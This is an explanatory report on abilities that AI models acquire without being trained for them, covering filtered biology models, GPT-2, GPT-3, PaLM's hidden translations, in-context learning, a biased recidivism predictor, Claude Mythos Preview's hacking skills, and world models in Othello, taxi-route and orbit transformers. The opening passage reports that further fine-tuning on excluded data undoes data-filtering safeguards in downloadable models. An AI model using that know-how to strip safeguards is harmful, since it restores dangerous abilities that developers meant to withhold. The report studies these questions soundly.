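When the team trained the filtered models further on the missing kind of data, the models regained almost all their lost performance. This took modest computing resources, though larger models needed more. Leaving out data is therefore a weak safeguard for a model that anyone can download and modify, at least against someone with the relevant data and skills. It may work better if the developer keeps the model on its own servers and controls any further training.

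The evidence for Evo 2 itself is less complete. Maiwald and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which further training on the excluded viral genomes improved some of the model's abilities, but without an unfiltered version for comparison, nobody can tell how much of the lost ability this restored. The protein tests also measure general skills, such as ranking mutations, and a model could do well on them without much helping someone trying to cause harm.

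## Next-word prediction on web text

The protein and DNA models borrowed their training objectives from language models. Between 2017 and 2020, researchers at OpenAI trained three increasingly large language models to predict the next piece of a text. Each could do tasks that had normally required a separate system and thousands of labelled examples. The researchers had hoped for more of these abilities than later accounts suggest, and they were often surprised by a detail, such as how little French text a model needed before it began to translate.

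### A single unit that tracked sentiment

In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) wanted a network that could learn to tell praise from complaint with very few labelled examples. Earlier networks trained on novels had done poorly at this. The team suspected that those networks were too small and that novels have too little in common with product reviews. They therefore trained a published recurrent network on 82 million Amazon reviews.

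A recurrent network reads a text in order and keeps a summary of it in a fixed-length list of numbers, called units, which it updates at every step. This network had 4,096 units and predicted the next byte, which in English text is usually one letter. Training took a month on four graphics cards.

To test the network, the team fitted a logistic regression to the values of the units at the end of each text. The regression correctly classified 91.8% of sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, compared with 90.2% for the previous best system, a combination of 30 models. With 11 labelled examples, it matched an older convolutional network that had used 6,920.

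The team had aimed for this kind of success, but they had not expected the regression to need so few units. They had fitted it with a penalty that pushes unneeded weights to zero, and very few units kept any weight. A simple cut-off on one unit's value correctly classified 92.3% of a set of longer film reviews, compared with 92.9% for all 4,096 units. In OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), the team wrote that they were "very surprised" that predicting the next character had led the network to learn the concept of sentiment.

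The researchers also held this unit at a fixed value while the network generated text, and this changed what the network wrote. It wrote favourable reviews with the unit at +1 and complaints with the unit at −1. Some of the complaints contained cheerful sentences, perhaps because the training data had over five times as many five-star reviews as one-star ones.

Keeping track of a review's tone lowers the loss on many later letters, because an angry review is more likely than a happy one to continue with "waste of money". This explains why the network would represent sentiment, but not why one unit was enough, which Radford and colleagues left as an open question.

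Part of the answer may be that the unit was less special than it looked. *Interpretability and Feature Representations*, a later critique, found that a classifier did almost as well without the unit, and sometimes better. A classifier given 100 random units also did better than one given only the sentiment unit. Other units must therefore contain much of the same information. The original comparison couldn't reveal this, because adding units that repeat the sentiment unit's information would hardly raise the score.

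The network's abilities were also limited to text like its training data. On Yelp reviews of businesses, its accuracy hardly improved after about ten labelled examples and ended slightly below that of a simple classifier based on common phrases. The network was also worse than one trained on novels at judging whether two descriptions of images or videos meant the same thing. The team suggested training on a broader mix of text.

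### GPT-2 and tasks without labelled examples

In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in web text. They enlarged OpenAI's earlier GPT from 117 million parameters to 1.5 billion and doubled the length of text it could process to 1,024 tokens, with only minor other changes to the architecture. They built a new dataset, WebText, from about 8 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with a score of at least three. They used the score as an easily obtained sign that someone had found the page worth reading.

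The team stated in advance why this might work. A system that can do many tasks has to estimate

p(output | input, task)

which is the probability of an output given both the input and the task. In ordinary text, the task is often part of the text itself. If a page says that a French phrase "translates as" something, predicting the next words well amounts to translating the phrase. The team speculated that a large enough model would learn to perform such tasks because doing so would help it predict the text.

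They tested GPT-2 without any further training:

| Task | GPT-2 | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about a passage (overlap with the right answer) | 55 | 89 for people |
| Summarising news (overlap with a human summary) | 21.4 | 21.0 for three random sentences from the article |
| French to English (BLEU) | 11.5 | 33.5 for the best system trained without translated pairs |
| English to French (BLEU) | 5 | Slightly more for replacing each word from a dictionary |
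| Factual questions answered correctly | 4.1% | 30 to 50% for systems that search documents |

BLEU scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how much it overlaps with a human one. By these measures, GPT-2 translated poorly and could barely summarise. It did much better at answering questions about a passage, where it equalled or beat three of four systems that had been trained on more than 127,000 examples of the task.

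The translation result surprised the team because they had deliberately removed non-English pages. When they checked WebText with a language detector, they found only 10 megabytes of French in 40 gigabytes of text, about 500 times less than earlier projects had used. Some of the French appeared next to an English translation. For example, one English article quoted a Canadian politician's post in French and then translated it.

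To get summaries from GPT-2, the researchers put "TL;DR:", which internet users write before a short summary, at the end of each article. Without this cue, the score fell from 21.4 to 15.0. Anyone who had tested GPT-2 only without the cue might have concluded that it couldn't summarise.

OpenAI announced in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it would at first release only a much smaller model, because people might misuse the full one. It listed possible misuses and allowed for others that "we can't yet anticipate".

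### GPT-3 and examples in the prompt

In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) kept GPT-2's design, except that some layers mainly attend to nearby tokens. They enlarged the model to 175 billion parameters and trained it on 300 billion tokens of web pages, books and Wikipedia. They tested it with prompts that contained solved examples of a task, typically 10 to 100, followed by a new case. For instance, a user could write "clou = nail, seau = bucket, plume =" and let the model continue. They called learning from examples in the prompt "in-context learning". The model's parameters don't change, so anything it learns this way is gone when the next prompt begins.

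Researchers had partly anticipated GPT-3's ability to take on a task from its prompt, though Bommasani and colleagues later wrote that nobody had. The GPT-2 team had already put example translations in their prompts, and Brown and colleagues trained GPT-3 to test the hypothesis that in-context learning would improve with model size as smoothly as the loss does. But that hypothesis was about the general trend, not about which tasks GPT-3 would be good at.

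These are some of the scores, as percentages of correct answers:

| Test | No examples | One example | Many examples | Best earlier system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia questions) | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 | 68.0 |
| WebQuestions (factual questions) | 14.4 | 25.3 | 41.5 | 45.5 |
| Natural Questions (detailed factual questions) | 14.6 | 23.0 | 29.9 | 44.5 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 | 68.0 |

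The earlier systems for the three sets of questions had all trained on examples of the task and could look up documents, while GPT-3 had to answer from its parameters. GPT-3 did badly on some other tests, including several of reading comprehension and one of judging whether one sentence follows from another.

On LAMBADA, several solved examples make it clear that the answer has to be the last word of the sentence. Without them, a language model also gives probability to other words that could come next. A single example was worse than none, and in the smallest model even many examples lowered accuracy by almost 20 percentage points. On most tasks, the benefit from examples grew with model size.

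Because of a bug, the team failed to remove some test questions from GPT-3's training data. They found that this made little difference to most scores. They did not settle whether GPT-3 learns a new task from the examples in its prompt or only recognises one from its training data.

### Translations hidden in the training data

In *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, Google researchers Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023) measured how often translations appeared in the training data of the language model PaLM. PaLM has 540 billion parameters and was trained on 780 billion tokens in many languages, to which its developers had not deliberately added any translations. The researchers used one program to find passages that mixed English with any of 44 other languages, and another to match sentences with the same meaning.

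Only 0.34% of the passages contained a translated sentence, but the dataset was so large that this came to more than 30 million translated pairs, with at least thousands for every language. The translations were also good. An ordinary translation system trained on 3.3 million of the French pairs scored 37.3 BLEU, compared with 38.1 for one trained on the same number of pairs from a standard translation dataset.

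To see how much these pairs mattered, the team trained smaller models on the same mixture of text and then removed one kind of material after another, replacing it so that the total amount stayed the same. The table gives BLEU scores for translating French, German, Spanish and Italian into English, with no examples in the prompt:

| Training text | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
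| Full mixture | 12.5 | 24.0 |
| Without translations | 5.1 | 22.2 |
| Without any mixed-language text | 3.9 | 22.4 |
| English only | 1.1 | 17.3 |

In the smaller model, more than half of the ability to translate came from 0.5% of the training text. The larger model lost much less of this ability without that text, and it could still translate after training on English alone. It may have learned from text that the filters missed, or from words that look alike in related languages, since the remaining ability was limited to languages written in the Latin alphabet. Nobody retrained the full PaLM without translations, so it is unknown how much it depended on them.

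A developer could have foreseen some of this by counting the passages in each language, since that number had a correlation of 0.94 with the number of translations. As with CLIP and its captions, however, the developer would first have had to think of counting the right thing.

Earlier tests had also underestimated PaLM's ability to translate. Researchers usually prompted it with English names of languages, such as "French:", but many of the hidden translations in its training data came after the language's own name, such as "Français:". When Briakou and colleagues switched to these names, PaLM answered in the right language 97% of the time instead of 69%. The average quality of its translations from English rose from 31 to 45 on a 100-point scale that compares sequences of letters. With five example translations in the prompt, the choice of name made no difference.

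### Why models learn from examples

In-context learning is harder to trace to particular documents, because it also works for tasks absent from the training data. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022), Chan, Santoro and colleagues suspected that it comes from how words are distributed in ordinary text. A rare word tends to occur in bursts. Suppose a surname makes up one word in a million overall, but one in 20 in an article about that person. A model that relies only on overall frequency has a loss of −ln 0.000001, or 13.8, whenever the name appears. A model that uses the name's earlier appearances in the article can reduce this to −ln 0.05, or 3.0. Training on next-word prediction therefore favours models that use the preceding text.

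Chan and colleagues tested the idea with handwritten characters from many alphabets, because they could control how often each one appeared. They trained small transformers on sequences of eight images, each followed by its label, and then a ninth image whose label the model had to predict. Each character had the same label throughout training, so a model could succeed by memorising the labels. In the "bursty" sequences, the ninth character also appeared three times among the first eight, so the model could instead look back and copy the label.

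After training, the team gave the models two characters that had never appeared in training, with four examples of each and the labels 0 and 1 assigned at random. Memorised labels were therefore useless, and guessing would be right half the time. The models did better when more of the training sequences were bursty, and when there were more different characters, each of them rarer. They also did better when a character's label changed from one sequence to the next, much as a word can mean different things in different texts. More varied drawings of each character helped too, which the team hadn't expected because the variety made the task harder. It helped because it hindered memorising even more than it hindered looking back at the examples.

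Most of these models could either learn from the prompt or remember labels from training, but not both. Language models do both. The team reproduced this by making some characters much more common than others, according to the rule

p(x) ∝ 1/x^α

where x is a character's rank from most to least common. With α = 0 all characters are equally common, and the models learned only from the prompt. With large α a few characters dominate, and the models mostly memorised those. At α = 1, where the tenth most common character appears a tenth as often as the most common one, they did both well. Word frequencies in many languages also follow this rule with α close to 1.

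The architecture also mattered. Recurrent networks of the same size did no better than guessing on the new characters under any settings the team tried. Researchers later traced part of the ability in transformers to attention heads called induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of a token and copy what came after it.

The models could not have recognised the new characters from training, which answers part of the question that Brown and colleagues left open. But these were small models that learned to label images, so the experiment shows that such data can produce in-context learning without showing that GPT-3 acquired it this way. It also suggests that researchers could predict, before training, that a transformer will be more likely to learn from examples if its data are bursty and have many rare items.

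### An ability nobody had looked for

Players of AI Dungeon discovered what else GPT-3 could do by typing things the game's makers had not planned for. For the same paper, Ganguli and colleagues searched their own language models for an ability that nobody had wanted. They chose predicting whether people who had been arrested would commit another crime within two years, a use they opposed.

They wrote prompts containing a few solved examples and descriptions of defendants from Broward County, Florida. An earlier study had shown these descriptions to people with little or no experience of criminal justice. Their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was right 63% of the time. COMPAS, a commercial program that calculates the risk of reoffending for courts, was right 66% of the time on these data. Neither is reliable, but the language model was nearly as accurate as a specialised product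 without any training for the task.

It also made racially biased errors. Its false positive rate, the share of defendants who did not reoffend but whom it predicted would, was 2.21 times as high for Black people as for white people when the description included race, and 1.5 times as high when it didn't. The ratio for COMPAS was 1.92, though its false positive rates were higher for both groups. In the language models, the bias began to grow only at about 12 billion parameters, so tests on a smaller model would have missed it.

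The researchers found this ability because they thought of a harmful use and happened to have data for it. In the same paper, they report their surprise that larger models were increasingly able to recommend products with very little data about users' preferences. A developer who tested only conversation and question answering would have found neither ability.

### Searching for untested abilities

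Most organised searches start from a list of dangerous abilities. The UK's AI Security Institute has tracked models' hacking skills since 2023 with increasingly difficult tests: first chat questions, then puzzles in which the model has to break into a practice system, and now simulated attacks with many steps. Such tests are good at measuring how an ability grows once someone has decided to look for it, but they become less useful as models improve. According to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved every task in the hacking test Cybench at the first attempt, so the test can no longer distinguish between strong models.

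Researchers have also tried to automate the choice of what to test. In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (2025), one model, the "scientist", invents tasks, and another, the "subject", attempts them. With OpenAI's GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 tasks that counted as new and interesting, in 25 groups that included Sudoku, debugging and interpreting legal texts. The tasks also included seemingly trivial operations that GPT-4o sometimes got wrong and that a person writing a test might not have thought to include.

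This covers far more ground than a human team could, but the scientist can propose only tasks it can think of. If the same model plays both roles, any abilities it fails to consider as the scientist will go untested in the subject. Scoring is also a weakness, because a model that can't do a task may not be able to tell whether another model has done it correctly. The search is therefore least reliable for abilities beyond the scientist's own. A search through text prompts would also be unlikely to find anything like the link between retinal photographs and sex, which took a large set of labelled images to discover.

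The result of every such search depends on how the tester words the task. A success proves the model has the ability, but a failure may only mean the prompt was wrong, as when prompts for PaLM used the English names of languages. Briakou and colleagues found better prompts by checking how people introduce translations in the training data. Outside researchers could do the same for other tasks if developers let them search the data, but few developers allow this for their strongest models.

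Another method is to give a model to a few users first. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages partly so that it could study each version's effects before releasing a larger one. More users try more kinds of input, but by the time they find a harmful ability, some people already have the model.

### What can be credited to next-word training in 2026

By late 2026, AI models had proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades and found weaknesses in cryptographic schemes. Next-word training alone does not account for these results, because developers now follow it with reinforcement learning. A model attempts a problem many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A proof checker can score mathematical proofs, and software tests can score code. The models also use tools, so they can run code to test an idea and try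 another if it fails. If developers reward a model for correct proofs, its ability to prove theorems is intended, even if they didn't foresee which theorems it would prove.

Next-word training still provides the starting point, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen attempts that the model sometimes makes. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, 10,000 attempts will give about ten successes to learn from, but if it never succeeds, there is nothing to reward. To measure what each stage contributes, researchers would have to compare the same model before and after reinforcement learning, with and without tools. Without such comparisons for the strongest models, nobody outside the companies can separate the effects. The results for GPT-2 and GPT-3 are clearer evidence of what next-word training can do, because those models had no other training.

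The clearest recent report of an unintended ability concerns computer security. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected companies because it was worried about the model's ability to find and exploit security flaws (Axios, *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks*, 2026). Anthropic (2026) said it set up Project Glasswing, through which these companies use the model to protect important software, because of capabilities it had "observed" in the model. It has since created three levels of access for security teams, which include later models.

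According to Digital Watch, Anthropic says that it did not explicitly train the model for these abilities and that they followed from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. The news report *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* makes the stronger claim that Anthropic did not train the model on security-related tasks. In the model's system card, Anthropic describes a "striking leap" on many benchmarks over its previous best model, which is consistent with a general improvement.

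Even if this account is right, the model had probably learned a lot about security from its training data. Public code comes with bug reports, security fixes and explanations of past attacks, so a model trained on it can pick these up without anyone selecting them, just as PaLM picked up translations. Training in programming also directly rewards finding bugs, and finding a security flaw is similar to finding any other bug. A developer trying to improve a model's programming could therefore have expected it to get better at finding security flaws, even if that wasn't the goal.

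The speed of the improvement was harder to foresee. The Decoder reports that the AI Security Institute estimated in November 2025 that models' hacking abilities were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. The first estimate implies 2.8-fold growth per year, and the second implies 5.9-fold growth. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded the faster trend, and the institute could not yet tell whether this was a new trend or a single jump.

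## Models that predict orbits, routes and game moves

It is hard to check how much a language model has learned of the rules behind web text or computer security, because nobody can write them all down. Board games, street maps and planetary orbits have rules that anyone can look up, so researchers have trained transformers on data from all three to study what a model has learned when it predicts accurately. A model trained on lists of Othello moves learned to keep track of the board. A model trained on orbits predicts the positions of planets almost perfectly, but it did not yield the law of gravity when researchers adapted it to predict forces.

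### An Othello board recovered from lists of moves

Two players play Othello on an eight-by-eight board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on discs across the whole board, not just on the previous move, as *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) points out.

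In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in a game of Othello from the list of earlier moves. They did not give the model the board or the rules. One version learned from 20 million games of random legal moves, and another from about 112,000 championship games. On new games, the top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time for the version trained on random games and 5.17% for the championship version, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. The team also trained a version without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, which excluded a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was only 0.02%, so the model had not simply memorised games.

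The team then used probes to test whether the model's activations encoded the state of the board. A probe made from a small neural network classified squares as empty, black or white with an error rate of 1.7% at the best layer, compared with about 26% when the model was untrained. Linear probes had error rates of at least 20%.

Li and colleagues tested whether the model used this information by adjusting its internal numbers until the probe gave a different colour for one disc, and then letting the model finish its calculation. The new predictions had an average of 0.12 errors when checked against the legal moves on the edited board, compared with 2.68 for the original predictions. The edits worked just as well for boards that no legal game can produce. The model could not have memorised moves for such boards, so this is strong evidence that it works out its moves from a representation of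 the board.

Li and colleagues looked for a representation of the board because an earlier study of chess had suggested that such models track it, but the form it took was less expected. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, trained linear probes to sort discs into "mine" (belonging to the player about to move) and "yours" (belonging to the opponent). Their accuracy reached 99.6%, compared with 75% for linear probes that sorted discs into black and white. A disc that stays black is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next, so a linear probe for black would have to reverse its weights every turn. The first linear probes thus failed because they sorted discs by colour, while the model represents them by whether they belong to the player about to move.

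With the right form, editing became easier. Adding a single list of numbers to the model's activations changed a disc's colour and left an average of 0.10 errors. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game and report that all of them learned the layout of the board, so the result isn't limited to one network.

### Many local rules instead of one general rule

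Othello-GPT seems to work out the board by combining many rules that each cover a few squares. It can't replay the game one move at a time, as a short computer program could, because a game can have 60 moves and the model has only eight layers.

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a neuron with such a rule. If a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron pushes the model towards treating B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. This is often but not always right, so other parts of the model have to correct the errors.

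Singh and colleagues looked for more of these rules by fitting a small decision tree, a series of up to four yes-or-no questions about the board, to each of the 2,048 neurons in one layer. For 913 neurons, the tree explained more than 70% of the variation in activity. They then switched off the neurons that responded to a particular pattern of discs. For moves outside the centre of the board, the model almost stopped predicting the move in 7.7% of cases where that pattern made it legal, compared with 0.8% of cases where a different pattern did. The neurons therefore do what their rules suggest, but the model usually has other ways to reach the same prediction.

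Some of these other ways don't need the full board. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, the model sometimes computed the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where it computed the correct board, and did so more often towards the end. As the board fills up, it becomes more likely that every empty square is a legal move, so simpler rules may be enough late in the game.

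A collection of local rules may be an adequate substitute for a general one. Any system that checks every square at the same time will look like many separate checks, even if one short rule could generate them all. But a correct general rule would make no mistakes, and Othello-GPT makes some. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) measured the total probability that the model gives to illegal moves, which stayed low for most of the game but reached 7.1% by move 58. The 0.01% error rate leaves this out because it counts only the model's top prediction.

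### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers with the GPT-2 architecture on routes through Manhattan. Each route gave the starting point and destination, followed by the turns as compass directions. They used records of taxi rides and a map with 4,580 intersections to generate three kinds of routes: shortest routes, shortest routes after random changes to street lengths, and random walks.

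The models did very well on the usual tests, so the team devised two others. The compression test checks whether a model accepts the same onward turns after two routes that reach the same intersection with the same destination. The distinction test checks whether, given two routes that end in different situations, the model recognises which onward turns are possible after one but not the other. The team also forced detours by replacing some of the models' turns with random legal ones.

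| Test | Shortest routes | Changed street lengths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top prediction is a legal turn | almost 100% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| Probe finds the current intersection | 91% | 92% | 99% |
| Compression (1 is perfect) | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Distinction, recall (1 is perfect) | 0.20 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Valid routes without detours | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| Valid routes, 10% of turns replaced | 8% | 3% | 100% |
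| Valid routes, 75% of turns replaced | 0% | 0% | 74% |

Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the street map that each model's routes implied. Even for the random-walk model, the map contained streets that ran in impossible directions and passed over other streets. A few random mistakes would not explain this, because when the team added mistakes at the same rate to routes from the true map, the resulting map was much closer to the true one.

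On the same tests, the version of Othello-GPT trained on random games did well. The version trained on championship games usually treated two openings differently even when they led to the same board, and it failed as soon as it was forced to change a move. For both routes and Othello, the model trained on random behaviour learned the rules better than one trained on skilled behaviour. Random moves lead to many situations that experts avoid, so a model may learn more about the rules from them. The random datasets were also much larger, but size is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The model trained on 31 million routes with changed street lengths did no better than the one trained on shortest routes, despite having ten times as many routes.

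### A faithful map with unreliable navigation

The incoherent map was reconstructed from the routes the model produced, but a model with a good internal map could still produce bad routes if it lost track of its position. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, argue that this happened in the random-walk model. For 99.6% of intersections, they could tell from the model's internal numbers whether the taxi was there, with at least 90% accuracy. They also edited the taxi's position in those numbers, much as Li's team had edited the board. In 93% of 200 tests, the model then took the turn that led to the destination from the new position. Without the edit, it never took that turn.

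Beckmann and colleagues think the failures occur because the model represents thousands of intersections with far fewer independent numbers, so the representations overlap. When a ride has already been long but is still far from its destination, which is rare in the training data, the signal for the true intersection weakens and the signal for another can become stronger. The model may then predict a turn that is legal only at that other intersection. When the researchers strengthened the correct signal after every turn, success on a version of the detour test rose from 63.1% to 71.9%, and the compression score rose from 0.52 to 0.69. This supports their explanation, but more than a quarter of the detour rides still failed.

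The defence applies only to models trained on random walks. In the shortest-route model, Beckmann and colleagues could identify only 12.7% of intersections equally reliably, and the model never succeeded on their detour test. Vafa's original criticism therefore still holds for the model that was best at finding the shortest route.

A better internal map also doesn't guarantee better navigation. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) trained a model to predict its own next internal state as well as the next turn. In Beckmann's comparison with an ordinary model of the same size, this training increased the share of streets a probe could recover (from 81.9% to 94.8%) much more than it increased success on the detour test (from 77.5% to 78.5%).

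### Why a high score does not select one explanation

Suppose there are two explanations of a model's success on a test: A, that it learned the true rules, and B, that it learned patterns that usually give the same answers. Probability theory gives the effect of a pass on the odds between them:

P(A | pass) / P(B | pass) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(pass | A) / P(pass | B)]

If the model would almost certainly pass under either explanation, the last fraction is close to 1 and the odds barely change. A pass is evidence only against explanations under which the model would probably have failed. Statisticians have long known that many different models can fit the same data equally well, which they call the Rashomon effect.

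Vafa and colleagues give an extreme example in their taxi study. In a variant of Connect 4, two players drop discs into seven columns, each holding 1,000 discs, until all are full. A program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions. Only positions with a full column test any knowledge of the board. The paper also proves that a model has recovered the rules completely if it always accepts exactly the legal next moves, but the random program shows that a model can score 99% and still be very far from recovering them.

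Further tests help if the explanations imply different results. Researchers can use probes and interventions. They can also change the conditions, as with the detours, to reveal whether a model depends on patterns that hold only in ordinary data. They need several of these tests because each leaves questions unanswered. The probe located the taxi 91% of the time in a model that failed easily when detours were added, and the detours alone couldn't show whether the model's map or its estimate of the taxi's position was wrong. The same problem arises in the dispute over whether protein models learn physics or short motifs, since both explanations fit the accurate predictions of shape.

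Another option is to transfer the model to a related task. If a model has learned the state of the system behind its data, that knowledge should help it learn other tasks that depend on the same state.

### The inductive-bias test

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, turned this idea into a general test. A learning system's inductive bias is its tendency to prefer some patterns over others when the examples fit many. For Othello, the test works as follows:

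1. The researchers choose the description of the state that they want to test for, here the position on the board.
2. They create 100 small datasets of 100 examples each. Every dataset gives each board a random label of 0 or 1, so two lists of moves that lead to the same board always have the same label.
3. They fine-tune a separate copy of the model on each dataset.
4. They give all 100 copies the same new lists of moves and record the labels that the copies predict.
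5. They compare the predictions for pairs of lists. If two lists lead to the same board, each copy should give them the same label. If they lead to different boards, the labels should match only about half the time.

The labels are random, so no prediction for a new board is right or wrong. The test measures only whether the copies group together lists of moves that lead to the same board.

A transformer trained to predict moves in 20 million Othello games had a legal move as its top prediction 99.9% of the time. But training did not improve its scores on a measure where 1 is perfect. The trained model scored 0.70 for pairs with the same board and 0.62 for pairs with different boards, while an untrained transformer scored 0.71 and 0.84.

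The trained model appeared to group boards partly by their legal moves. The score for different boards was 0.46 when they had the same legal moves and 0.63 when they didn't, which makes sense because predicting legal moves doesn't require telling such boards apart. Beckmann and colleagues found a similar pattern in the taxi model, where intersections with the same legal turns had similar representations. The model could still distinguish these intersections, so grouping by legal moves doesn't rule out a detailed map.

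Other results in the same paper also suggest that the Othello transformer had learned more than its scores imply. After fine-tuning, it predicted which colour had more discs with 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for a transformer trained on this task from scratch, so its earlier training must have taught it a good deal about the board. The inductive-bias test is better evidence of what a model readily uses when it has few examples than of everything it has learned.

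### Planetary orbits without Newton's law

For the main experiment, Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million sequences of planets moving around stars and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next positions. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position. Its average squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that the planet stays where it is.

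In Newton's physics, the state of such a system consists of the bodies' masses and their relative positions and velocities. The team ran the inductive-bias test using simple functions of this state instead of random labels. The fine-tuned copies often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for very similar ones.

The team then fine-tuned the model to predict the force between a planet and its star. According to Newton, this is

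F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. A planet's mass hardly affects its orbit, so the model could not work it out from the positions alone. The researchers therefore included two correct forces from each test system in the training data, which left only the effect of distance to predict within that system.

Finally, the researchers applied symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to the model's predicted forces. It found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. None resembled Newton's law, and one was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)). When they replaced the transformer with a simple method that received the true masses and distances, the same search found Newton's law all five times. This shows that the search could find the law, but not that a network could have learned it from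 positions alone.

### Recovering forces by changing the training

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attribute part of the failure to how Vafa's team represented positions. The team divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated each as a separate token, so the model had to learn which intervals were next to each other. Liu and colleagues found that it had learned this only roughly. A linear probe explained 86% of the variation in the true coordinates, which is probably not accurate enough to calculate distances and forces.

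Liu and colleagues instead gave the model the coordinates as ordinary numbers. They also added random noise to the earlier positions during training, so that the model would learn to cope with its own small errors. They then varied how many earlier positions it could use. For a short time step Δt, Newton's laws give approximately

next position = 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

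and the acceleration depends only on the current position if the star's mass is fixed. The last two positions are therefore enough. With more of them, a model can also fit an ellipse, the shape of an orbit according to Johannes Kepler, and continue the curve without calculating any force.

The number of positions determined which of these descriptions appeared in the model:

| Earlier positions available | Variation in force explained by a probe | Variation in the ellipse's shape explained by a probe |
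|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.9% | about 90% |
| 100 | about 90% | 99.8% |

A general-purpose transformer can learn to represent Newtonian forces, but only with the right restriction. Liu and colleagues chose two positions because they already knew the form of Newton's laws, and a scientist studying an unknown system would not have that knowledge. Their task was also easier than Vafa's, with a single planet and a star of constant mass. The evidence comes from probes, so it doesn't establish that the model uses the forces to make its predictions.

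### Whether a good predictor needs the scientist's theory

One could argue that the orbit model was trained only to predict positions, which it learned to do, and that a predictor can be useful without containing the scientist's theory. Liu's results partly support this argument. The model given 100 earlier positions predicted orbits more accurately than the one given two, because fitting a whole curve is less sensitive to noise. Training for accuracy alone would therefore favour a model that fits ellipses over one that calculates forces.

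The objection also shows a limit of the inductive-bias test, which requires researchers to choose in advance how to describe the state. A model that represented orbits as ellipses would have much of the same information in another form, but might do badly on a test based on positions and velocities. That could explain some of the result in Vafa's orbit study, but probably not all of it, because the model represented space so poorly.

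The objection is much weaker when someone wants to use the model for more than its original task. A driver who never leaves the planned route could rely on the shortest-route taxi model, but it would be useless in a city with roadworks. If a collision knocked a planet onto a new orbit, a model that fits an ellipse to the last 100 positions would mix the old orbit with the new one, while a model that calculates forces would need only two positions from after the collision. Liu and colleagues expect models based on forces to work better in unfamiliar situations, but they present this as speculation and did not test it.

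## What training loss does and does not foretell

The orbit model predicted positions almost perfectly, but its score did not show which physics it had learned. Similarly, developers of language models can forecast a planned model's loss quite accurately from the losses of much smaller models, but their forecasts of what it will be able to do have been much less accurate.

### The formula for loss

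Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 transformers with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They fitted the final losses with a scaling law:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the lowest possible loss, that of an ideal predictor, which still can't be certain of the next word because people can continue a text in many ways. The second term is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text. The other letters are constants that researchers estimate from finished training runs.

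Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, later corrected the constants. They recovered 240 of the original results from the positions and colours of the dots in a published chart, and obtained

L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

Doubling the parameters reduces the second term by 21%, and doubling the text reduces the third by 22%. Neither change affects the other term, so enlarging a model without giving it more text helps less and less. The formula gives these losses for two models from DeepMind:

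| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Floor | Parameter term | Data term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.817 | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.00 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.817 | 0.082 | 0.075 | 1.97 |

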